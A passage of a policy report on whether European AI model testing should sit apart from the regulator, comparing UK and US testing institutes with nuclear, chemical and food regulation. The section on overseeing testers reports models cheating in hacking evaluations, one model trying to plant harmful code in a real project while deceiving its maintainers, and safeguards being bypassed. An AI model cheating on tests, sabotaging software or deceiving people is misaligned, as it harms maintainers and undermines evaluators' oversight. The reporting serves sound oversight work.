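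Some people draw a different conclusion from the lack of knowledge. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that states halt dangerous AI advances while people keep using today's safe applications. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares a joint research institute to an international team of alchemists, who are no better at turning lead into gold than one alchemist working alone. It also warns that the institute's head might struggle to refuse enthusiastic researchers who wanted to build more powerful systems.

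This is a serious objection to a laboratory that tries to build a safe superintelligence, but it has less force against one that only studies existing models. Testing whether a model is dangerous may be much easier than building a safe one, just as testing gold is much easier than making it. Inspectors would also need such a test to enforce a halt on dangerous advances, unless the halt simply limited computing power.

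## Whether companies cooperate more with testers who cannot punish them

So far, the evidence for the claim that companies share more with people who can't fine them has come from aviation, where pilots told NASA things they would not tell their regulator. There is now some evidence from AI too. For more than two years, the British and American governments have run institutes that test frontier models by agreement with the companies that make them. Neither institute can fine a company, demand a model from it or keep one off the market, so they are the closest existing equivalent to a separate European testing body.

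### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is part of the British government. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It measures models' dangerous abilities, tries to break their safeguards, and publishes much of its research. It gets models through voluntary agreements, and CEPA says OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shared theirs before release. Because companies trust AISI, it can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

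The institute has influence even without legal powers. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer in mid-2026, reports that the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that its work feeds into regulation, and that its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister on AI.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements and helps companies develop voluntary standards.

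The centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. The government has since renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026) quoted two former officials as saying that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

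### What voluntary access has produced

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Looking Ahead* that the British institute had evaluated 16 models by March 2025. By that December it had evaluated more than 30. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the British one counts models and the American one counts evaluations, and one model can go through several evaluations. Some of the American evaluations were of models that the companies had not yet released. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.

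The institutes' own figures don't show whether their testing made anything safer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits the institute's close relationships with companies for getting flaws fixed before models come into wide use. The most specific example is a secondhand account published by CEPA, written by a Google Public Policy Fellow about an institute that tests Google's models. It says that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let people use the model to develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed in time. The example probably sounds more dramatic than it was, because getting past a safeguard does not mean someone can make a weapon. Still, the fixes are a real result, and OpenAI did not have to be threatened to cooperate.

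The companies' own documents give some support. Transformer looked at the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The American centre may have found some too, because its agreements allow for classified testing, and a company could hardly publish those results. Companies may also mention government tests because doing so makes a launch look responsible.

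Fixing the flaws that testers find doesn't make a model secure. In December 2025 the institute could still get past the safeguards of every model it had tested, although doing so took 40 times longer than it once had, according to MLex's summary of its findings, *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The institute's work may explain some of that improvement, but companies also have their own security teams and reasons to stop misuse.

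Outsiders can't tell how often companies refuse, because the totals cover only completed work. They leave out requests that companies turned down, tests that companies cut short, and models that the institute didn't know about until they were on sale. Thirty models could therefore be nearly everything the institute asked for or only half. An institute that depends on goodwill has little reason to publish a list of the companies that refused. Anthropic's reported decision to launch Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute became public through the press.

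A government caused the largest known loss of results. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the American centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the reports, and complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

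ABC News slightly overstates the case when it reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Under the centre's new name, NIST has since issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, a draft on how to measure the help AI gives people, and an item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. None of this shows that the centre could still publish an awkward finding about an American company.

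### Why the record can't settle the question

Testers without regulatory powers can get a good deal of access, but the record doesn't show whether they get it because they lack those powers. Establishing that would require a comparison with a regulator that had similar scientists and asked the same companies for similar models over the same period, and there wasn't one. By the time the British institute had evaluated 16 models, the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations, and it could not compel access until August 2026.

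The cooperation may have other explanations. The British institute hired well-known researchers from the leading companies, including DeepMind, and CEPA thinks this helped to build trust. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", and government testers can draw on secret national security information that companies don't have. A company thus gets expert help in finding its product's faults, probably at little cost. The institute itself wrote in December 2025 that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk", and didn't give its inability to fine them as a reason.

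Comparing the two institutes also suggests that lacking the power to punish companies isn't enough to get their cooperation. Neither institute has that power, yet the companies' reports credit only the British one with finding flaws. It has more than three times as many staff and has had much steadier political support, which seems a likelier explanation for the difference than fines.

The idea that testers need to keep their distance from enforcers is even harder to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic in 2026. The US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which took them offline for a time. Formally, the decision came from the Department of Commerce, which also contains the testing centre, and Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier. The tests apparently had little influence on the decision, but to a company, the testers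 worked for the department that had just shut down a product. If companies share only with people who can't punish them, we would expect the testing to have largely stopped. But two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was carrying on as before.

Perhaps companies trusted the scientists in spite of the department next door, or perhaps they didn't dare refuse testing because that department could block their products. In the second case, the power to punish helped produce the cooperation. Voluntary access may depend on a threat in Britain too. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister for AI whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A company that wants to avoid such requirements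 has a good reason to give testers generous access to its models. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which would make sense if the alternative were a regulator.

Now that the AI Office can demand access, researchers can make a better comparison by checking whether companies share the same models with it as early and as fully as with the British institute. But the British institute has had a three-year head start in earning companies' trust, which could also explain any difference.

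### The price of goodwill

An institute that can't demand a model can test only the version a company chooses to provide. The British institute first tested an early version of Mythos. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* points out that the institute's later report found a substantial gap in ability between that version and the final one. The gap doesn't imply trickery, since models often improve in the last weeks before release. But a government that relied on the first result would have underestimated the model, and the institute had no power to require the final version from Anthropic.

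Companies can also limit testers' access without refusing it. They can give access one week before launch instead of six weeks, or let testers send questions to a model without seeing how it works inside. Testers can complain, but doing so could endanger their access to the company's next model.

This could affect what the testers write. If the success rate in the weapon trial rose from 10% to 30%, an institute could report that the model "tripled novices' success on laboratory tasks" or that there was "some evidence of assistance, with considerable uncertainty about real-world relevance". Both would be accurate, but the company would much prefer the second. Scientists like cautious wording anyway, so the institute's staff could choose it without lying or even feeling that they were giving way to the company.

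The British institute, AISI, has published findings that reflect badly on its partners, which is some evidence against the worry. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to attack software that other programs rely on. It has also named the companies whose models misbehaved in its own tests. But outsiders can't see its drafts or the findings that never became reports. A fair check would be to give the same models to evaluators who don't need the companies' goodwill and see whether their conclusions are consistently harsher.

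People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. The Commons committee's chair called this a "clear conflict of interest". The case shows how few people work on AI in and around the British government, and that making a body a funder of research instead of a regulator doesn't prevent close ties with industry. It doesn't show that anyone has influenced a test, because ARIA is not the testing institute.

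In the United States, the lack of powers also made it easier for the government to ignore the centre. It has no basis in statute, nobody in government or industry has to listen to it, and the White House could replace its director and stop its reports without changing any law. According to the Brennan Center, the executive order gave the job of setting up classified tests to the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency instead.

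A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the centre in law, keeping it inside NIST, and calls for a study of moving it out. Some members of Congress would move it from the Commerce Department to another department, because Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. This is the European argument for separating the promotion of AI from its oversight, although here there is no regulator to separate the scientists from.

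### Sharing secrets with a regulator

If companies do confide in testers who can't punish them, the testers then have to decide what to tell a regulator. Thurnherr and colleagues considered this for the AI Office and the British institute in a policy brief for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They sort the two bodies' possible dealings into four levels:

- In collaboration, teams from both work on the same problem together.
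- In coordination, each adapts its work to the other's, for example by agreeing who evaluates which models.
- In communication, they tell each other things without expecting the other to act differently.
- In separation, each works alone.

Most of what the two bodies do falls under the first three. They could jointly test models already on sale, share testing tools, recognise each other's results and tell each other about incidents. Thurnherr and colleagues would have them work separately on tests that need sensitive information or deep access to a model, such as tests for national security threats before release. The two bodies would also separately handle risk estimates that draw on companies' private data, and reports of highly sensitive incidents such as break-ins at AI companies.

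The brief's main reason for keeping some information apart is confidentiality, since a secret is easier to steal when more people hold it. The brief lists the AI Office's role as a regulator among the differences to bear in mind, but it doesn't argue that companies would stop talking to the British institute if the Office could hear. Its argument supports keeping some information apart but not the stronger claim about fines, because confidentiality would be just as good a reason to keep secrets from another research institute.

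The division would still be awkward in practice. If the British institute ran the weapon trial on a model before its release and found a large effect, the AI Office would need that result more than any other, but separation would bar the institute from sharing it. The institute could perhaps tell the Office only that the model deserved a closer look. That would reveal no trade secrets, and the Office could then use its own powers to repeat the trial.

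Recognising each other's results creates a different problem. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that British tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. But a bad result might then count against a company in Brussels, so the company would be unwise to treat the British institute as harmless, even though the institute couldn't fine anybody. The same would be true of a European laboratory. The more the AI Office used its findings, the less its lack of powers would reassure companies.

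### Germany's new institute

Germany has chosen the separate model, at least on paper. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council decided to establish an AI Safety and Security Institute, fulfilling a commitment Germany made at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes the institute's mandate as purely non-regulatory. It is meant to evaluate frontier models and give the government technical advice, leaving enforcement to the AI Office and the national authorities.

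For now, though, it is a "virtual" institution that draws on staff at two regulators, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. A ministry spokesperson said in early August that this core team was already at work, and the formal announcement followed on 31 August.

The main dispute is over what the institute should study. The National Security Council's decision seems mostly about AI's effects on cybersecurity. The core team has a wider remit, in which the information security office covers security and the network agency covers safety. The government has since promised to expand the institute's subjects and staff in a second phase, but hasn't said exactly how far. Researchers had proposed a broader design in October 2025, and current proposals from outside government would add weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI to the institute's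 subjects. Under the narrowest reading, the German institute wouldn't run the weapon trial.

The government also wants the institute to evaluate the opportunities of advanced models as well as the risks, and to pass security findings on to businesses and civil society. Evaluating opportunities gives the institute a milder version of the AI Office's problem of having to both promote AI and police it. Passing on security findings could put off companies, which may not want an institute that has seen their unreleased models to brief German industry.

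Interest groups have argued that the institute must be clearly distinct from the two regulators, because developers would otherwise not trust it. Supporters of a European laboratory make the same prediction, and Germany may soon provide a small test of it. If developers share unreleased models while the institute still depends on regulators' staff, they are less worried than these groups think. If they wait until it separates from the regulators, the groups' case will be much stronger. The test would be fairly undemanding, because the power to fine the makers of frontier models belongs to the Commission, not to either German authority.

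### Who oversees the testers

On 21 July 2026 the British institute reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A week later it discovered that, during a routine hacking test, a model had tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainers. One of them spotted the code and rejected it, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The test involved 122 runs with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model acted against real people or organisations.

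AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges the institute's own part in the incident. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their filters, as evaluators commonly did, and it hadn't reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models became more capable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's general security systems raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

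A company's regulator would question it about this, but the institute has no regulator. It investigated itself, published the results and announced live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access and a review of its past tests. Anthropic, whose model was responsible for nearly all the misconduct, said it would also assess the transcripts. The institute also planned an independent review by METR, although the two were still settling its scope when the report came out.

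Each of these reviewers has something at stake. The institute would look better if the review mostly blamed the model, while Anthropic would benefit if it mostly blamed the test. METR knows the subject as well as anyone, but its own work is testing frontier models, so it might find strict new rules for testers inconvenient. Much therefore depends on whether METR can examine anything it wants, including earlier tests, or only questions the institute has agreed to.

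Parliament could also press for answers. In the same September letter, the Commons committee asked the minister how Britain requires companies to report incidents like the escape of OpenAI's models, and whether those requirements are adequate. Both questions also apply to a public institute that runs the same models with fewer safeguards than any customer gets.

Moving evaluation to a separate body would have one advantage that doesn't depend on companies' trust. If the AI Office ran a test that went wrong in this way, the enforcer would be investigating itself. A separate laboratory could answer to the Office for how it contains the models it tests, much as companies do, and somebody with legal powers could order it to stop. But the law would have to require this. A laboratory that governments had set up to be free of the regulator might well object to the regulator's inspections, probably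 on the grounds that they threatened its independence.

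## What happened when other fields separated or merged science and regulation

Governments have been testing AI models for only about three years, too short a time to show whether a separate institution keeps its scientists independent. Nuclear power, chemicals and food have much longer records. Their regulators also depend on scientists whose findings can cost companies a lot of money, and governments have tried both separating science from regulation and combining them. But the best-known cases don't all involve the same kind of separation, and in the most famous one, the regulator got its own research office.

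### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, American law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to license the stations and keep them safe. The AEC also paid for most of the country's research on reactor safety, much of it at government-owned laboratories.

The conflict became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks in an ordinary reactor, the cooling water escapes, and a back-up system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water never reached the core. At public hearings over the next two years, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that its cooling rules rested on weak evidence, and some said their superiors had discouraged them from raising doubts. The division that developed new reactors also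 controlled the safety research, so the staff who licensed reactors had to ask it for the experiments they needed.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 separated the promotion of nuclear energy from its regulation by abolishing the US Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's development work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and its regulatory work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most nuclear countries have since accepted the principle of separation. *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection*, published by the French nuclear regulator ASNR, explains that the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an effective separation between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. This requirement still allows the regulator to keep its own scientists.

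The 1974 Act put research inside the regulator by creating an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research within the NRC. The AEC's history is therefore closer to a reason for keeping scientists in the AI Office than for removing them. An equivalent reform in Brussels would move the innovation units out of the AI Office and keep a research budget for the enforcers.

Congress did want to limit that research. A Senate committee expected the office to check companies' safety claims but not to work on basic reactor design, because a regulator that had produced the design data would later have to defend that data. The office also pays others to run most of its experiments, often at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Jean-Christophe Niel, then head of France's nuclear safety institute, said that many nuclear regulators fund research but none carries it out, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n°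 196* (2024), the record of a hearing before the French Parliament's science office. The American arrangement is therefore a compromise in which the regulator chooses the questions and employs people who can judge the answers, while outside laboratories do most of the research.

The split didn't change attitudes quickly. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. It also found the NRC too absorbed in licensing new plants to give enough attention to safety overall. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and kept their old habits.

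The NRC's handling of its own science was mixed too. In 1975 it published a large study of the chance of a serious reactor accident, with a summary that made the danger look tiny. After pressure from Congress, it asked outside scientists to review the study, and they found that it greatly understated the uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. A regulator can evidently correct its own science in public, but this correction took more than three years and required outside pressure.

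The NRC also has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with an official position. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly its senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut until its owner had shown that the plant could withstand nearby earthquakes. The NRC rejected the argument the following year. The case shows that a right to dissent inside a regulator can produce written criticism that is very inconvenient for the regulator, though one case doesn't show how many other staff kept quiet.

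### The Red Book

In the 1970s American regulators and companies fought over which chemicals cause cancer. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after rats that ate large amounts of it developed bladder tumours, but Congress stopped the ban. Companies suspected that agencies first decided what to regulate and then wrote the science to fit. An industry group proposed that a central panel of scientists outside the agencies judge the evidence.

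Congress asked for a study of the idea, and in 1983 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, soon called the Red Book after its cover. It popularised two terms. *Risk assessment* means using evidence to estimate how much harm a hazard might do to people. *Risk management* means choosing what to do about it, which also involves costs, practicality, law and public values.

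The Red Book divides risk assessment into four steps, which also fit the invented trial of whether an AI model helps novices make weapons:

- Hazard identification asks whether the thing can cause harm at all. For the model, this is whether it gives novices any real help.
- Dose-response assessment asks how the harm changes with the amount. The model might help much more after a month's use than after a day's.
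- Exposure assessment asks how many people encounter the hazard, and how much of it. Here the question is how many people who want such a weapon could use the model.
- Risk characterisation combines the other three into an overall estimate, with its uncertainty.

The trial covers the first step of a risk assessment and part of the second, so an official who treated a gap of 20 percentage points as a full assessment would be guessing at the rest.

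The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management clearly distinct, but advised against putting them in separate organisations. One reason was that moving the scientists elsewhere wouldn't remove policy choices from their work. Assessors have to make dozens of choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as whether to count benign tumours in rats, or how to estimate the effect of a small dose from the effect of a much larger one. A cautious choice leads to stricter rules, whoever makes it. In the weapon trial, somebody similarly has to decide how closely the harmless tasks must resemble the dangerous ones before success counts as a warning.

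The committee also thought that assessors and managers needed to talk, so that managers could explain which options they were considering and assessors could explain how far a decision could rely on their numbers. A distant panel might answer a question that no manager needed answered. It would also add delay, and the agencies would still need their own scientists to interpret its reports. The committee thought the main difficulty was how little anyone knew about the hazards, which reorganising the experts wouldn't change.

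The United States separated science from regulation in workplace safety. From 1970, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studied dangers at work and recommended limits, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a regulator in another department, decided whether to make them binding. NIOSH's scientists were independent, but OSHA could ignore their recommendations. During the 1970s, NIOSH recommended limits for about a hundred hazards, and OSHA turned only a small share of them into rules.

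The committee recommended functional separation. Agencies would write and publish each assessment before making a decision, have independent scientists review it, and set rules in advance for making uncertain choices. The committee also proposed a central board outside the agencies to improve methods for assessing risks, while the agencies would keep doing the assessments. A European AI laboratory that developed tests for the AI Office to use would divide the work in much the same way.

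American agencies adopted the Red Book's vocabulary, and regulators elsewhere copied it. But keeping the assessors inside the agencies left them exposed to political pressure. Scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a draft assessment of the cancer risk from formaldehyde ready in 2017. The agency's political leaders suspended the work in 2018, a new administration revived it in 2021, and the final version appeared only in 2024. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was closing the research office that did such assessments.

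The case of NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, weakens this argument for a separate institution, because separation from the regulator gives an institute little protection when the same government controls both. In April 2025 the US government sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, though it later withdrew many of them.

### Food after mad cow disease

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people. Scientific committees had been advising the European Commission on the disease for years, but they worked for departments that were also responsible for farming and industry. An inquiry by the European Parliament accused the Commission of putting the beef market ahead of public health. It also complained that British scientists and officials had too much influence over the committees' advice.

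The Commission first tried a smaller reform, moving the committees in 1997 to its department for consumers and health, away from the officials who managed the markets. A 2002 law then created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency with its own legal identity, management board and budget. EFSA assesses risks, while the Commission and the member states decide what to allow. They must take EFSA's opinion into account, but they can also consider other legitimate factors, such as economic effects or what the public will accept. The Red Book had advised against dividing assessment and decision between separate institutions in this way.

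Unlike CERN, EFSA has no laboratories and mainly reviews other people's studies. A company that wants to sell a pesticide has to pay for the safety studies and submit them.

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, put this system under severe strain. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two bodies had looked at different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies, including studies of commercial weedkillers that contained other ingredients. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also used companies' unpublished studies.

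Nearly a hundred scientists wrote to the Commission to defend IARC's conclusion, and more than a million Europeans signed a petition for a ban. Journalists then found that the German report EFSA had relied on repeated long passages from the manufacturers' application. The German institute replied that this was normal practice where it agreed with the text. The institute had been set up in response to the BSE crisis and was separate from the authority that approves pesticides in Germany.

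The member states renewed the licence for five years in 2017, after months of deadlock. EFSA reviewed glyphosate again and reported in July 2023 that it had no critical areas of concern, though it listed gaps in the data. The member states twice failed to reach the required majority for or against, with France and Germany abstaining. The decision then fell to the Commission, which renewed the licence until December 2033.

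The separation protected the assessment from the people making the decision. Several governments would have found a worrying report politically convenient, but EFSA didn't produce one. A minister who wanted a ban had to argue for it openly on other grounds. But the separation also made it easier to avoid responsibility, since governments could abstain and the Commission could point to EFSA.

Separating the assessors from the decision-makers did much less for trust, because critics mainly objected that the evidence came from the manufacturers and that nobody else could check it, rather than that the Commission had put pressure on EFSA. In 2019 an EU court ruled that EFSA had to release details of the secret studies, and the EU passed a law on the same problem. Since 2021 EFSA has published companies' studies early in the process, apart from confidential parts. Companies must also register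 studies before they begin, so that they can't hide the ones with unfavourable results.

Those changes probably addressed the critics' complaint better than another layer of separation would have, but they can't correct flaws in older evidence. In late 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, citing signs that Monsanto, glyphosate's main manufacturer at the time, had helped write it without disclosing this.

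### France puts its experts and its regulator together

France recently made the opposite reform. From 2002 its nuclear experts worked at a public institute, the IRSN, which did research and assessed safety but gave no orders. The regulator, the ASN, licensed and inspected nuclear sites, and became independent of the government in 2006. *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France* (Lorino, 2024) traces the arrangement to public anger at official secrecy over fallout from Chernobyl. The IRSN's predecessor had belonged to the French atomic energy commission, which ran nuclear sites, so the first purpose of the separation was to make the experts independent of an operator.

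The IRSN was probably the closest thing Europe had to the institution some people want for AI. It employed 1,725 people at the end of 2021 and spent 39% of its budget that year on research, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Niel said that work for the ASN made up only 25–30% of its activity.

In early 2023 the government announced that it would merge most of the IRSN into the ASN. It wanted to build new reactors and expected far more cases to review. It argued that a single body would handle them more efficiently, be more independent and bring research together. The National Assembly rejected the merger that year, then passed it in 2024 by 260 votes to 259. The new Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR) began work on 1 January 2025.

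The claim about independence has merit, because keeping the IRSN's experts separate from the regulator had left them closer to ministers. The IRSN answered to five ministries, whereas nobody in government may give instructions to the five commissioners who run the regulator. A supporter of the merger told a committee of the Assemblée nationale in March 2024 that the experts would leave the government's supervision and join an independent authority.

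OPECST, the French parliament's science office, had made another argument for the merger in a July 2023 report. It described expert assessment and decision as a continuum, and suggested that the most important separation might be the existing one between the ASN's commissioners and its staff. According to the Sénat, the ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, likewise argued that only the commissioners made decisions and that they were wholly separate from the departments doing expert work.

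This argument is harder to apply in Brussels. The AI Office prepares decisions for the Commission, whose members are politicians responsible for trade and industry as well as for safety. They are at some distance from the scientists, but much less insulated than the French commissioners.

Opponents thought the existing system already worked. Niel, who had been the ASN's director general for ten years before he ran the IRSN, told Parliament that every official audit had found it sound. Lorino points out that stopping a large reactor costs about €1.2 million a day, so whoever decides whether to stop one is under pressure, however independent the law makes them. An expert in another organisation can study the danger more calmly. A report that passes between two institutions is also easy to publish, and the IRSN had published most of its opinions since 2016.

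CGT Équipement's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a trade union's case against the merger, adds that experts should do their own research to keep their knowledge current and their judgement independent. This is a reason to keep evaluators and researchers together, wherever they work, and a reason against building a laboratory for long-term AI research while leaving the AI Office's testers with no research of their own.

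### The French rules

Parliament required the new regulator, ASNR, to distinguish assessment from decision in its internal rules, and its *Décision n° 2025-DC-005* (2025) sets out how. For each case, one team prepares the decision. If that team needs an expert assessment, it discusses its questions with the head of the expert team and then sends them in writing. Nobody can belong to both teams. The manager who signs off the assessment can't have worked on the decision or supervised those who did.

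The two teams still meet regularly and tell each other about their contacts with the companies. The experts must explain their conclusions to the people who decide. They can also raise a problem nobody asked about and, if it is serious enough, begin an assessment after consulting the other managers concerned. In an emergency, the person responsible can decide before the assessment is finished, but must tell both teams first.

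Staff had objected to an earlier draft, which repeatedly described assessments as "orders", as if experts worked only on request. The regulator's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, admitted that the draft had satisfied nobody. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 201* (2025) records that the regulator then rewrote the passages on how experts and case teams work together and added the experts' right to raise problems themselves.

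Publication is the weakest part. The regulator normally publishes an expert opinion at the same moment as the decision it informed, although the commissioners can choose to release it earlier. The commissioners therefore control when the public sees the science. If the AI Office followed the same rule and its second weapon trial found almost no effect, outsiders would usually see the result only after the Commission had acted, too late to influence the decision. If the Commission dropped the case, no decision would trigger publication. Under the French rules, other assessments are "generally" published too, which leaves more discretion.

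### The first two years

The merger hasn't caused the collapse that some opponents feared. Niel had expected it to bring together about 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 civil servants. The regulator had 2,126 staff at the end of 2025, so if many people left, it replaced them. But it may have replaced experienced people with beginners, which the total wouldn't show.

The merged body has continued to publish expert opinions, listed month by month from January 2025 (ASNR, 2025). The IRSN gave the ASN 179 opinions in 2024 (ASNR, 2025). A fair comparison would include how many opinions the merged body publishes in a normal year, how critical they are, and how often the commissioners depart from them.

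Research has also continued. In November 2026 the regulator opened facilities at Cadarache, in southern France, to study safety systems that work without pumps or outside power. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) reports that the regulator wants to use what it learns in its own assessments of new reactor designs. If Niel was right about other regulators, France's current approach is unusual.

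Funding has been a concern from the start. Two months before the merger, Doroszczuk said the new body was €19.4 million short of the €158.1 million it needed for running and investment costs, which included research programmes already under way. A Sénat committee later asked that the regulator not be forced to hold back its research spending. Critics of a single body expect funding shortages to reduce its research even if nobody decides to end it.

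Some of the new safeguards arrived late. The ethics commission first met on 11 December 2025, almost a year after the merger, and by March 2026 ASNR had not yet set up the scientific council that the law requires. ASNR reported that month that its director general was encouraging staff to move between the regulator and the organisations it oversees, because specialists are scarce. Abadie himself came from the national agency for radioactive waste, according to the Assemblée nationale (2024). The rules should keep him out of decisions about that agency for three years, including those on its planned underground store.

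It's harder to tell whether the merger has made decisions faster, which was the government's main practical reason for it. The commissioners took 29 decisions and gave 19 opinions in 2025, but neither number shows how long a case took. OPECST had warned that the organisation might stall or even get slightly worse before it improved. Even after merging with an institute of some 1,700 people, the regulator was looking for a consultancy in October 2026 to assess the environmental study for two new reactors at Gravelines, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026). It may have wanted a second opinion or been short of staff.

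France has replaced institutional separation with functional separation, which will be tested when the experts find something that would delay a reactor the government badly wants. The merger has already shown that a separate institute lasts only as long as the law that created it, since the IRSN was abolished by one vote despite its good record and strong support from its staff.

### How far these cases apply to AI

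None of these reforms moved a regulator's scientists into a research laboratory. EFSA comes closest, but it doesn't run experiments. The best precedent for a separate laboratory is the IRSN before 2025. Its record suggests that such a body can serve a regulator well for two decades, provided the regulator can put questions to it and the public can read the answers.

The strongest evidence, from the AEC and the BSE crisis, is for independence from whoever promotes the technology. The evidence that scientists also need to work in a different organisation from the enforcer is weaker. EFSA's steadiness over glyphosate supports that separation, but the regulator's neglect of NIOSH's recommendations is evidence against it.

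AI changes much faster than any of these technologies. French reactors have a full safety review every ten years, and EFSA's second review of glyphosate, a molecule that stayed the same throughout, took more than three years. A frontier model may have a successor within months, and its maker can alter it overnight. If a separate institution took three years to assess a model, nobody would still be using it when the assessment was finished. The risk of delay raised in the Red Book is therefore more serious for AI. But testing methods also go out of date faster, which strengthens the case for protecting some scientists from casework.

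Nuclear power also differs from AI in who has the expertise. Public laboratories did much of the early work on nuclear power, so governments had experts who had never worked for a reactor company. With AI, the companies have most of the expertise as well as the models.

EFSA avoids a similar problem by law. It can't fine a pesticide company, but it doesn't depend on companies' goodwill for evidence, because a company that withholds the required studies doesn't get its product approved. The AI Act has no such approval stage, so a European AI laboratory built like EFSA would have the same independence but would need some other legal right to companies' evidence.

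Even with those files, it would lack the independent research that let IARC reach its own conclusion on glyphosate. Scientists with no connection to Monsanto had been studying glyphosate for decades, and anyone could buy it. Outsiders can't study an unreleased model unless its maker or the law gives them access.

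## Whether Europe can staff and pay for two bodies

The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. If a separate laboratory hired ten of them, the Office would lose a quarter of the people best able to judge a company's safety report. But the laboratory might attract researchers who would never work for the Commission, so Europe could end up with more AI safety scientists and a weaker regulator. The laboratory could cost from a few hundred million euros to tens of billions, depending mostly on whether it builds frontier models.

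### How many people work on safety

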